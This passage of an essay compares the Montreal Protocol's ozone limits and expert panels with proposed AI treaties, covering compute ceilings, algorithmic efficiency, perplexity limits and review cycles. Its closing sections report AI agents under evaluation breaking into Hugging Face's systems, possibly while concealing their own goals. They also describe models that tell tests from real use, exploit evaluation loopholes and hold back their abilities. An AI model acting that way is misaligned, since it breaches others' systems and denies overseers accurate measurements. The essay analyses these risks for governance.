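On these figures, the 1987 text would have prevented about two-thirds of the extra cancer in 2100, which is a lot for a treaty that its members soon judged inadequate. The share depends on how fast CFC use would have grown without a treaty, which nobody can observe. The contrast between a doubling and a 10 per cent peak depends much less on that assumption, because CFCs accumulate under the first schedule and decline under the second.

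Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated only the world without a treaty, in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They assumed production of ozone-depleting substances would grow by 3 per cent a year. The planet would have lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020, relative to 1980, and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn would have more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

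In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed about constant until 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, once the air had become cold enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole. Tropical governments that waited to act until their own ozone declined would have had decades of reassuring measurements, and no cut in emissions could then have reversed the collapse in time.

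### A fixed ceiling when algorithms improve

The stock that matters for AI is knowledge of how to train models efficiently. Researchers add to it every year, and there is no drain, because a published method does not decay the way CFC-12 does. Effective compute combines this knowledge with computing power. If a treaty allows C operations in a training run, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years

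effective compute = C × gᵗ

To keep effective compute level, the limit has to fall to C ÷ gᵗ. A one-off cut therefore only buys time, whatever its size.

Estimates of g differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computing power needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months (plausibly five to fourteen), close to a threefold gain a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put many AI tests on a single scale and found a gain of about sixfold a year. Part of the gap is probably because the studies measured different things. Predicting text well is mostly a result of pretraining, the first stage of training. The second stage, post-training, teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions, and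 its benefits show up far more clearly in tests of ability.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue for a much lower figure at small scale. Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Together, these gains come to less than a hundredfold over eleven years, or less than about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest of the 22,000-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor widens as training runs get bigger.

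The table applies all three rates to a ceiling on training compute.

| | 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until efficiency gains undo a 50% cut | 21 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Time until they undo a 99% cut | 11 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Where a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP must stand after five years to hold effective compute level | 1.3 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
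| Rise in effective compute over ten years if the limit is halved in that time | 29-fold | 29,500-fold | 30 million-fold |

A treaty that copied the 1987 schedule, with a halving spread over about a decade, would hardly slow the rise in effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it multiplies effective compute by about 59,000 over ten years, and the halving would reduce that to about 29,500. The halving could keep effective compute from rising only if efficiency improved by no more than about 7 per cent a year, far below even the lowest estimate.

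These figures exaggerate the failure in one respect, because companies would have used more computing power without a limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. With threefold annual gains in efficiency, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, so a 29,500-fold rise takes just under four years. A slowly halving limit would therefore spread roughly four years of progress over ten. That is a substantial delay, comparable to the effect of the 1987 text, under which skin cancer would have doubled instead of quadrupled. If training runs had stopped growing for other reasons, the delay would be much shorter.

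### Recent evidence on the rate

Two disclosures in late 2026 suggest that efficiency has improved at least as fast as the older estimates indicated. On 22 November OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published measurements of how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed set of text excluded from their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these measurements for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times faster.

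The measurements do not show how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. They may also exaggerate the acceleration, since the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says the held-out sample is small.

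Anthropic said on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes the co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the training compute and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

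Vladimir Nesov, commenting on LessWrong under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that Anthropic's largest models may well be exceptions that used more. Nesov guesses that a batch of improvements in 2026 gave about a threefold gain in efficiency on its own. If that guess is right, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the improvements would now need about 10²⁶.

The disclosure points to a weakness in the looser proposals for an AI treaty. The 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling that Miotti and Aguirre favour would not have stopped any of those models, although some were among the most capable in the world.

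### Whether a limit would slow efficiency research too

In the table, efficiency improves at the same rate whatever happens to computing power. That is doubtful, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI bought for research in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of the models it released. If chips are the bottleneck, a treaty that reduced their number would also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

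The findings of Gundlach and colleagues strengthen this argument. If much of the historical gain came from methods that help only in very large runs, researchers confined to smaller runs would benefit less from them and might never discover the next one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might save 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Measuring progress only in large runs would greatly overstate what the technique could do under a low compute ceiling.

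Davidson nevertheless expects the effect to be small in practice. Davidson's question is whether AI systems could speed up their own development on a fixed supply of chips, which is close to the question of what happens under a fixed limit. Companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, in Davidson's view. If so, the size of their training runs barely changes between measurements, and they could have made most of the gains they report at constant scale. Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle the matter. The argument is a reason to keep the high estimates for a ceiling near today's largest runs. It is much weaker for a ceiling that keeps falling, which would force developers down to scales where many modern methods give little benefit.

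Economists have not settled how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on leading AI companies to estimate how well research staff and computing power substitute for each other. In one version of their model, they substitute easily. In another, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with frontier models, they hardly substitute at all. With so few companies in the data, the answer depends on the choice of model.

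American export controls restricted the chips that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could buy, yet its V3 model came close to the best of its time using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The shortage gave DeepSeek a strong reason to work on efficiency. But it still had thousands of chips for experiments, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen under a deep cut in total compute.

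The design of the limit probably matters more than any of these estimates. A ceiling on single training runs does not limit the total supply of chips. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could finish a maximum-size run in under three hours at peak speed. Its owner could do several runs a day, each testing a different idea, and would have a strong incentive to do so because efficiency would be the only legal way to make better models. Chips that would have spent months on one giant run would also be free for research. The ceiling might well speed up research on efficiency at the permitted scale.

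A percentage cut in total computing power would slow research more. Suppose, generously, that halving the supply of chips halved efficiency's growth rate on a logarithmic scale, from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold. Over ten years, efficiency would still rise 243-fold, and effective compute would rise about 120-fold under a halved limit. The slowdown in research would greatly reduce the growth, but a halving would still be far too weak to hold AI abilities where they are.

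### Why MIRI would restrict research

MIRI's researchers accept this arithmetic and do not rely on a ceiling alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that predate the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody could recall the many that developers had released openly. To leave a margin for better algorithms, the ceiling is a little below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art when MIRI drafted the treaty.

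If the compute needed to match a given model fell threefold a year, the margin would not last. After a little over four years, developers could match a model trained at the 10²⁴ ceiling with less than 10²² FLOP, and the draft treaty does not require anyone to report a run of that size. After five years, matching it would take about three days on 16 H100 chips at full speed, and the treaty lets anybody keep that many outside monitored facilities. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the same run would take just over two hours after five years. In MIRI's version of this argument, widespread consumer computers eventually become dangerous. Its researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

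They give two further reasons to restrict research. First, progress is uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. A jump like that would give inspectors little warning. Second, an approach other than deep learning, the method behind current AI, might need far less computing power and make the ceiling irrelevant.

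Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research on training general-purpose AI more efficiently, on spreading training across sites outside the monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort such work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. In training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. This would help inspectors enforce the research ban, since an unfamiliar method in the training code would be evidence of prohibited research.

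The scope of the ban is still unsettled. The draft covers only work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification, and it encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. *Article VIII*, in the version of the treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much broader. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or cheaper to develop, deploy or use. This would include a way to run an existing chatbot on half the electricity.

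The Montreal Protocol never needed to limit research. Research in chemistry produced the substitutes that made CFCs unnecessary, so the parties wanted more of it. In AI, research that gets more out of the same computing power is the main thing that defeats a limit on that power. A partial limit that leaves research out is easier to sign but won't work for long. Anyone who proposes one needs either a much steeper schedule of cuts than the Montreal Protocol's or something other than computing power to limit.

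### Disagreement over what to limit

The 1987 Protocol assigns each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which is its effect on ozone per tonne relative to CFC-11, and limits the weighted total. A tonne of CFC-12 did the same damage in 1995 as in 1987, so a given limit in weighted tonnes always allowed the same amount of damage. But a given number of FLOP can train a more capable model as training methods improve, so a fixed FLOP limit becomes less strict over time. For that reason, OpenAI has suggested measuring the trained model itself.

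*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post by OpenAI's chief scientist that accompanied the company's measurements, proposes that companies compare models by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, and perplexity measures how unsure it is on average. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining. Perplexity falls when a developer uses more computing power or better algorithms, so a limit on perplexity would not need a threefold cut every year to hold models at the same level of capability.

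Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the core of the plan. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and he expects researchers to become less able to check whether models are behaving as intended. Developers would commit not to cross agreed limits until the tools for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. At the pace METR measured for 2026, a developer would pass through the 0.68 to 0.70 range in about seven weeks, so companies would have very little time to agree on anything once they had entered it.

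On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a general principle in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving" limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), a short commentary, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because companies would at least have to show that their safeguards were adequate, but the limits would only loosen. OpenAI's plan is therefore much closer to Finke's proposal for relaxing a ceiling under agreed conditions than to the Montreal Protocol, whose limits tightened.

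Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would look closer to any fixed limit than an equally capable rival. Scoring models on the same text, per character instead of per token, would remove much of the difference.

Gaming is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a hypothetical model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in the test text. An auditor would notice that trick, but could miss a subtler one or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

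The measure does not capture post-training. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Post-training and the move to models that reason at length before answering accounted for most of the improvement. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, which could then design better systems while staying within the perplexity limit.

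Larsen and colleagues also raise a problem that applies to compute limits: companies may keep finding better algorithms that the rules stop them from using. A company that broke the agreement could then use those algorithms to jump most of the way back to the old trend, and a thief could give them to a rival. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because the delay has value and later versions of the standard could close the gaps. They would favour it much more strongly if it also limited algorithmic progress. That brings them close to MIRI's position, though they start from very different views.

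Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that makes up much of post-training. The last drawback is the most serious for anyone hoping to tighten a limit over time, because each tightening would move more of the progress into post-training, which the limit does not measure.

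Kaplan's post also disclosed the 10²⁶ FLOP figure, which weakens the case for compute limits just as Anthropic was criticising the main alternative. McCandlish responded by keeping the FLOP threshold and lowering it. According to IT之家, Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ as the threshold for the rules on large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. The recommendation came when California's law had been in force for less than a year, which shows how soon a FLOP threshold goes out of date.

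Another option is to limit all the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, including in experiments. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of this work. The definition has to hold up even when companies relabel their projects to escape it, so it errs toward counting harmless activities as capabilities work rather than missing relevant ones. It exempts some safety research and product development, but Westover and Sheffield would drop those exemptions if auditors found them too hard to judge. Such a limit would cover the experiments that a ceiling on single runs leaves unrestricted, and if chips are the bottleneck in efficiency research, it would also slow the growth of the stock itself.

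It would also require outsiders to know what every large group of chips is being used for, which is far more than a company has to reveal to show that one run stayed under a ceiling. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. No treaty or law yet requires any company to report such figures.

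## Expert panels and scheduled reviews

A weak limit gets stronger only if someone can show the people with the power to change it that it is too weak. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels collected the evidence on ozone, and the treaty scheduled reviews of that evidence at meetings where governments could vote on new limits. Governments have set up several expert bodies on AI since 2023, but none reports to anyone who could lower a limit on computing power.

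### Article 6

Under Article 6 of the 1987 text, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Communities, the parties "shall assess the control measures" beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened.

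Two other clauses connect the reports to the limits. Under Article 2(9), the parties base adjustments on the Article 6 assessment, and under Article 2(4) they had to consider the assessments before they could cancel the halving due in 1998. The parties had to discuss the findings by a known date, at a meeting that could change the limits, but they did not have to tighten any limit, however bad the findings were.

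The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up four panels at a meeting in The Hague in October 1988, before the treaty had come into force, and the parties endorsed them the following May. In UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989), the agency's head, Mostafa Tolba, pointed out that the requirement for reviews "at least" every four years allowed the panels to meet every two years if the science kept moving quickly. The next full set of reports appeared at the end of 1991, a year before the Copenhagen meeting. At that meeting, according to UNEP's *Decision IV/13*, the parties asked the technology panel to report every year. While the parties were tightening the CFC limits, the gap between reviews was two years, half the maximum the treaty allowed.

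### Who sits on the panels

The parties merged the technical and economic panels in 1990, which left three panels. Hundreds of atmospheric scientists work on the Scientific Assessment Panel's reports. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel consists mainly of specialists in how light affects living things and chemical reactions. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes, costs and requests for exemptions.

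UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* describes a panel of about 18 to 22 members, roughly half of them from Article 5 countries, with five committees of about 20 people each, on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. Governments nominate the members, but current government representatives may not serve, and members may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. They write by consensus, must record minority views, and do not recommend policy.

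Many committee members have worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. The panel needs them because it answers practical questions, such as whether a factory can clean circuit boards without a CFC solvent, and the people who know the answers are usually engineers who do that work. Without them, governments would have to take each company's word that no substitute existed. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the technology panels much of the credit for the treaty's tightening, partly because members learned from other firms how to do without the chemicals.

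An engineer whose employer sells a chemical has a reason to say the alternatives aren't ready. The panel tries to limit this bias with a code of conduct and guidelines on disclosing conflicts of interest, and it is harder for one member to mislead a committee that includes people from rival firms. Expert advice still did not prevent the parties from deadlocking over American use of methyl bromide in 2003.

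### Finding the cause of the ozone hole

When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists had three explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. Chlorine from CFCs might be destroying the ozone, nitrogen compounds that form when the sun is most active might be destroying it, or the winds might have changed and brought in air that already held less ozone.

Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that during the talks most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had a natural cause. The models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and the few ground measurements of ultraviolet radiation showed a decrease. The negotiators largely set the hole aside and agreed to halve CFCs based on a prediction of future ozone loss.

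In August and September 1987, around the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol, NASA flew two research aircraft from southern Chile into the polar vortex, one of them through the altitudes where ozone was disappearing. Their instruments measured chlorine monoxide (ClO), which forms when a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. If CFCs were responsible, ClO should be abundant where ozone was scarce, and it was. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) put reactive chlorine at 50 to 100 times its usual level, enough to explain 60 to 100 per cent of the rapid loss that September. The nitrogen theory required high levels of nitrogen oxides, but the aircraft found low ones. The scientists concluded that the observations had ruled out both natural explanations.

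NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* dates the end of the expedition to October 1987, a few weeks after the signing. In November, when the treaty was two months old, a scientific conference confirmed the findings and American lawmakers began calling for new negotiations.

### Measured losses over populated countries

The campaign explained the ozone hole over Antarctica, where almost no one lives. The Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA and four other agencies had formed in October 1986, looked for losses elsewhere. More than a hundred scientists reanalysed nearly all the existing ground and satellite measurements instead of reviewing published results.

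Watson, Albritton and colleagues announced the results in March 1988. After allowing for the solar cycle and a natural oscillation in tropical winds, they found that average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north, a band that includes most of Europe and the United States, had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent between 1969 and 1986. Winter losses were 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, larger than the 0.8 to 2.0 per cent that models had predicted.

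The panel also rejected earlier reports, based on satellite data, that the world was losing about 1 per cent of its ozone every year. It traced most of this apparent loss to a plate in the instruments that had degraded in orbit at a rate earlier researchers had misjudged. Discarding the exaggerated figure made the panel's own smaller one much harder to dismiss. One panel member, Mack McFarland, was a scientist at DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, which announced later that month that it would stop making the chemicals.

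### What the panels told the parties

In 1989 the Scientific Assessment Panel calculated how much chlorine the atmosphere would hold in 2060 under different cuts. The level at the time was about 3 parts per billion, and the Antarctic ozone hole had begun to form when it was between 1.5 and 2.

| Emissions of CFCs and halons | Other chlorine compounds | Chlorine in 2060 (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|
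| Freeze at 1985 levels | Continue to grow | 9.2 |
| 50% cut by 2000 | Continue to grow; HCFCs replace half the CFCs cut | 7.2 |
| 95% cut by 2000 | Continue to grow; HCFCs replace half the CFCs cut | 5.4 |
| 95% cut | Solvents held at 1985 levels; no replacement with HCFCs | 3.6 |
| 100% cut by 2000 | 100% cut by 2000 | 1.9 |

Only the measures in the last row would bring chlorine back to roughly the level at which the hole had appeared. Delegates did not need to understand polar chemistry to see that a 50 per cent cut was inadequate. Even a 95 per cent cut would leave more chlorine in the air than in 1989 unless governments also controlled the substitutes and solvents.

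The technical panel assessed what industry could manage. In a July 1989 note to delegates, Tolba summarised its finding that countries could cut CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000 and eliminate them by about 2005. They could cut halon emissions by 50 to 60 per cent by 1997, and could eliminate halons if they accepted more fire damage. The economic panel did not expect cost to be the obstacle, provided developing countries received help. Tolba added that each year of delay might set back the ozone layer's recovery by a decade, and recommended the technical panel's dates.

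In London the parties set the CFC phaseout for 2000, five years earlier than the technical panel had thought feasible. The date came from the Helsinki pledge of May 1989, which governments had made before the panels finished their reports. But the reports made it hard for anyone to argue for keeping the original 50 percent cut.

The same thing happened more quickly before Copenhagen. The 1991 assessment found that ozone was declining in every season everywhere outside the tropics, according to WMO's timeline of ozone science. The panel's summary, which NOAA hosts, reported that ozone losses over northern mid-latitudes were faster in the 1980s than the average since 1970, by about 2 percentage points per decade. The technology panel judged that developed countries could give up nearly all their controlled chemicals between 1995 and 1997.

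In February 1992, NASA announced that its aircraft had measured record levels of chlorine monoxide over New England and eastern Canada. Within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phaseout, and President George H. W. Bush promised to end American CFC production by the end of 1995. The Arctic air warmed early that spring and no northern ozone hole opened, but the parties adopted the same date in Copenhagen in November.

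### Experts, framing or interests

Political scientists disagree about how much of this was due to science. Peter Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agree on how a problem works and what governments should do about it. Its members gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the resulting policies.

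This account fits the events of 1988 to 1990 well, because the findings came before the proposals, but it fits 1987 badly, because the experts had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole, the most alarming evidence. The account is also circular. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* reproduces Haas's list of members, which includes Benedick and another senior State Department official as well as Rowland, Molina and the British scientist Joseph Farman. If the officials who made American policy belonged to the community, then it influenced American policy almost by definition. Britain is a better test. Farman's team discovered the ozone hole, yet the British government resisted deep cuts in 1987, so having the experts at home was not enough to win its support.

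Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that facts alone do not determine policy and that much depends on who interprets them. Litfin gives a large role to "knowledge brokers", people in agencies such as the EPA who translated research for policymakers. They emphasized how much chlorine would accumulate rather than the small ozone losses that models predicted for the near future. In Litfin's account, the ozone hole influenced the Montreal talks, even though negotiators officially ignored it, because it made precaution seem sensible.

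The 1989 table supports Litfin's argument about framing, since the people who prepared it had the same chemistry as everyone else and chose to present it as chlorine levels. The ClO readings of February 1992 also support it, since they led to a new American policy even though no Arctic hole had been measured. The argument's weakness is that almost any outcome can be attributed to some framing. The EPA's brokers made much the same case before and after March 1988, but the measurements had changed, and DuPont reversed its position within weeks of refusing three senators' request to stop production.

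In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta expect a government to push for strict rules if its country is vulnerable to the damage and can cut pollution cheaply, and to be reluctant if the country is safe and cuts are expensive. This predicts governments' positions in 1987 reasonably well but does less to explain why those positions changed. Between 1987 and 1989, the British government went from resisting deep cuts to hosting a conference on saving the ozone layer, although Britain's climate and its people's susceptibility to skin cancer had not changed.

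The estimates of the damage and the cost changed, and the panels supplied both. The interest-based account therefore has to include the science, and Haas's account has to include interests to explain why the same science persuaded some governments sooner than others. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, similarly finds that neither a chemical firm's pursuit of profit nor expert consensus is a sufficient explanation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts more weight on companies' control of the technology but accepts that regulation drove some of the innovation. The record from 1987 to 1992 is too short, and too many things happened at once, to determine how much each factor contributed. It does suggest that panels are most useful when governments are already inclined to act and need to know how far they can go.

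### Expert bodies on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest counterpart to the ozone assessments. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the British government commissioned it, according to IISD. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than a hundred experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. The writers had full control of the text and made no specific policy recommendations.

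In August 2025 the UN created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years as individuals, with no more than two from any one country or employer. It publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus short briefs, and may not cover military AI. It presents the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss AI, after which the co-chairs write a summary. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

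Of these bodies, only national AI security institutes, such as Britain's, test models themselves, and they depend largely on voluntary agreements with the companies. The US government has begun to put more pressure on developers. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. In an earlier directive, the government had asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities.

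| | Ozone panels | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel | National institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess ozone science, effects and substitutes | Summarise research on emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Test models and study safeguards |
| Members | Scientists and industry engineers | Over 100 experts | 40 appointed individuals | Government staff |
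| Access | Open measurements; companies' technical knowledge | Published research; companies review drafts | Published research | Some unreleased models |
| Publishing cycle | At most four years; technology yearly | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs | Irregular |
| Link to a binding decision | Parties must assess the limits | None | None | Varies; can delay a release |

The UN's AI panel has had trouble with its independence from both governments and technology companies. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recounts the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed. Everyone wanted the panel protected from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly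 for large American ones. The ozone treaty's technology panel had far more people from industry and did well with them, but the governments it advised knew how they would use its answers.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train it, and expects this omission to carry over into policies that hold nobody responsible. Litfin's argument suggests taking the objection seriously, since the choice to count chlorine affected which cuts looked sufficient.

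### What the AI bodies cannot yet supply

Ozone scientists could measure the damage directly. Their instruments measure the total ozone in a column of air and have given comparable readings for decades, and American and Soviet stations could check each other's results. Nobody has an equivalent unit for the harm from AI. Researchers can count fraud cases or cyberattacks, but these counts cover only current misuse and give little idea how close a loss of human control might be.

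The cause is also unsettled, although researchers now have a real event to study. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach in September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory.

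Like the ozone hole in 1986, the breach is alarming and has several possible causes. The panel's default explanation is that people neglected basic security. Its more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The difference matters for a compute limit because better security could prevent the next breach under the first explanation but would only postpone it under the second. Researchers could in principle test the two explanations by varying the training and the safeguards one at a time, which is easier than the ozone researchers' flights through the polar vortex. Outsiders would need access to the agents and their training records, which belong to the company.

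The resolution also does not require governments to act on the panel's reports. At the launch of the first one, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments that they could no longer claim not to have known (UN, 2026). An AI treaty could copy Article 6 almost word for word, but the article worked in a treaty whose parties could outvote a reluctant government. If Washington and Beijing each held a veto, either could keep the limit unchanged whatever the report found.

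### Reviews at the speed of AI

*Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (Reuters, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity would grow between about 100-fold and 4,000-fold over a four-year review cycle, and three- to eightfold in the single year that Article 6 gives experts to write their report. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a compute ceiling set at one review would allow 81 times as much effective compute by the next.

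AI bodies have already shortened the review cycle. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains that the report added shorter updates, two of them in late 2025, because the field moves too fast for one report a year. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach came out about two months after the event. But Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Ozone Trends Panel found the satellite error by rechecking its data, which took well over a year.

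The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has passed. A sensible AI treaty would therefore schedule cuts that do not depend on a report, and use yearly reviews and urgent briefs to speed them up.

### Capability tests as a measure

Tests of what models can do, such as whether they can find security flaws or help a novice make a weapon, are the likeliest substitute for ozone readings. Like chlorine readings, they measure a cause of possible harm rather than the harm itself, but they could still be useful. The 1989 panel had seen the ozone hole appear when chlorine reached 1.5 to 2 parts per billion, which gave the parties a level to aim for. Nobody knows the corresponding score on an AI test, and the UN panel's three conditions suggest that capability alone would not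 determine it.

The tests also have a flaw that atmospheric instruments never had, because a model, unlike ozone, may behave differently when it is being measured. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A low score may mean that a model is weak, that the test was poor, or that the model held back.

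A high score is much more trustworthy than a low one, since a model that finds a serious security flaw in a test has shown that it can. Tests therefore suit a limit that only tightens, because a high score could bring a scheduled cut forward but a low score would never justify raising the ceiling. Some cuts would still come late because a model had hidden what it could do. Tests are a much worse basis for the AI treaties that begin with a strict ceiling and relax it once the results look reassuring.

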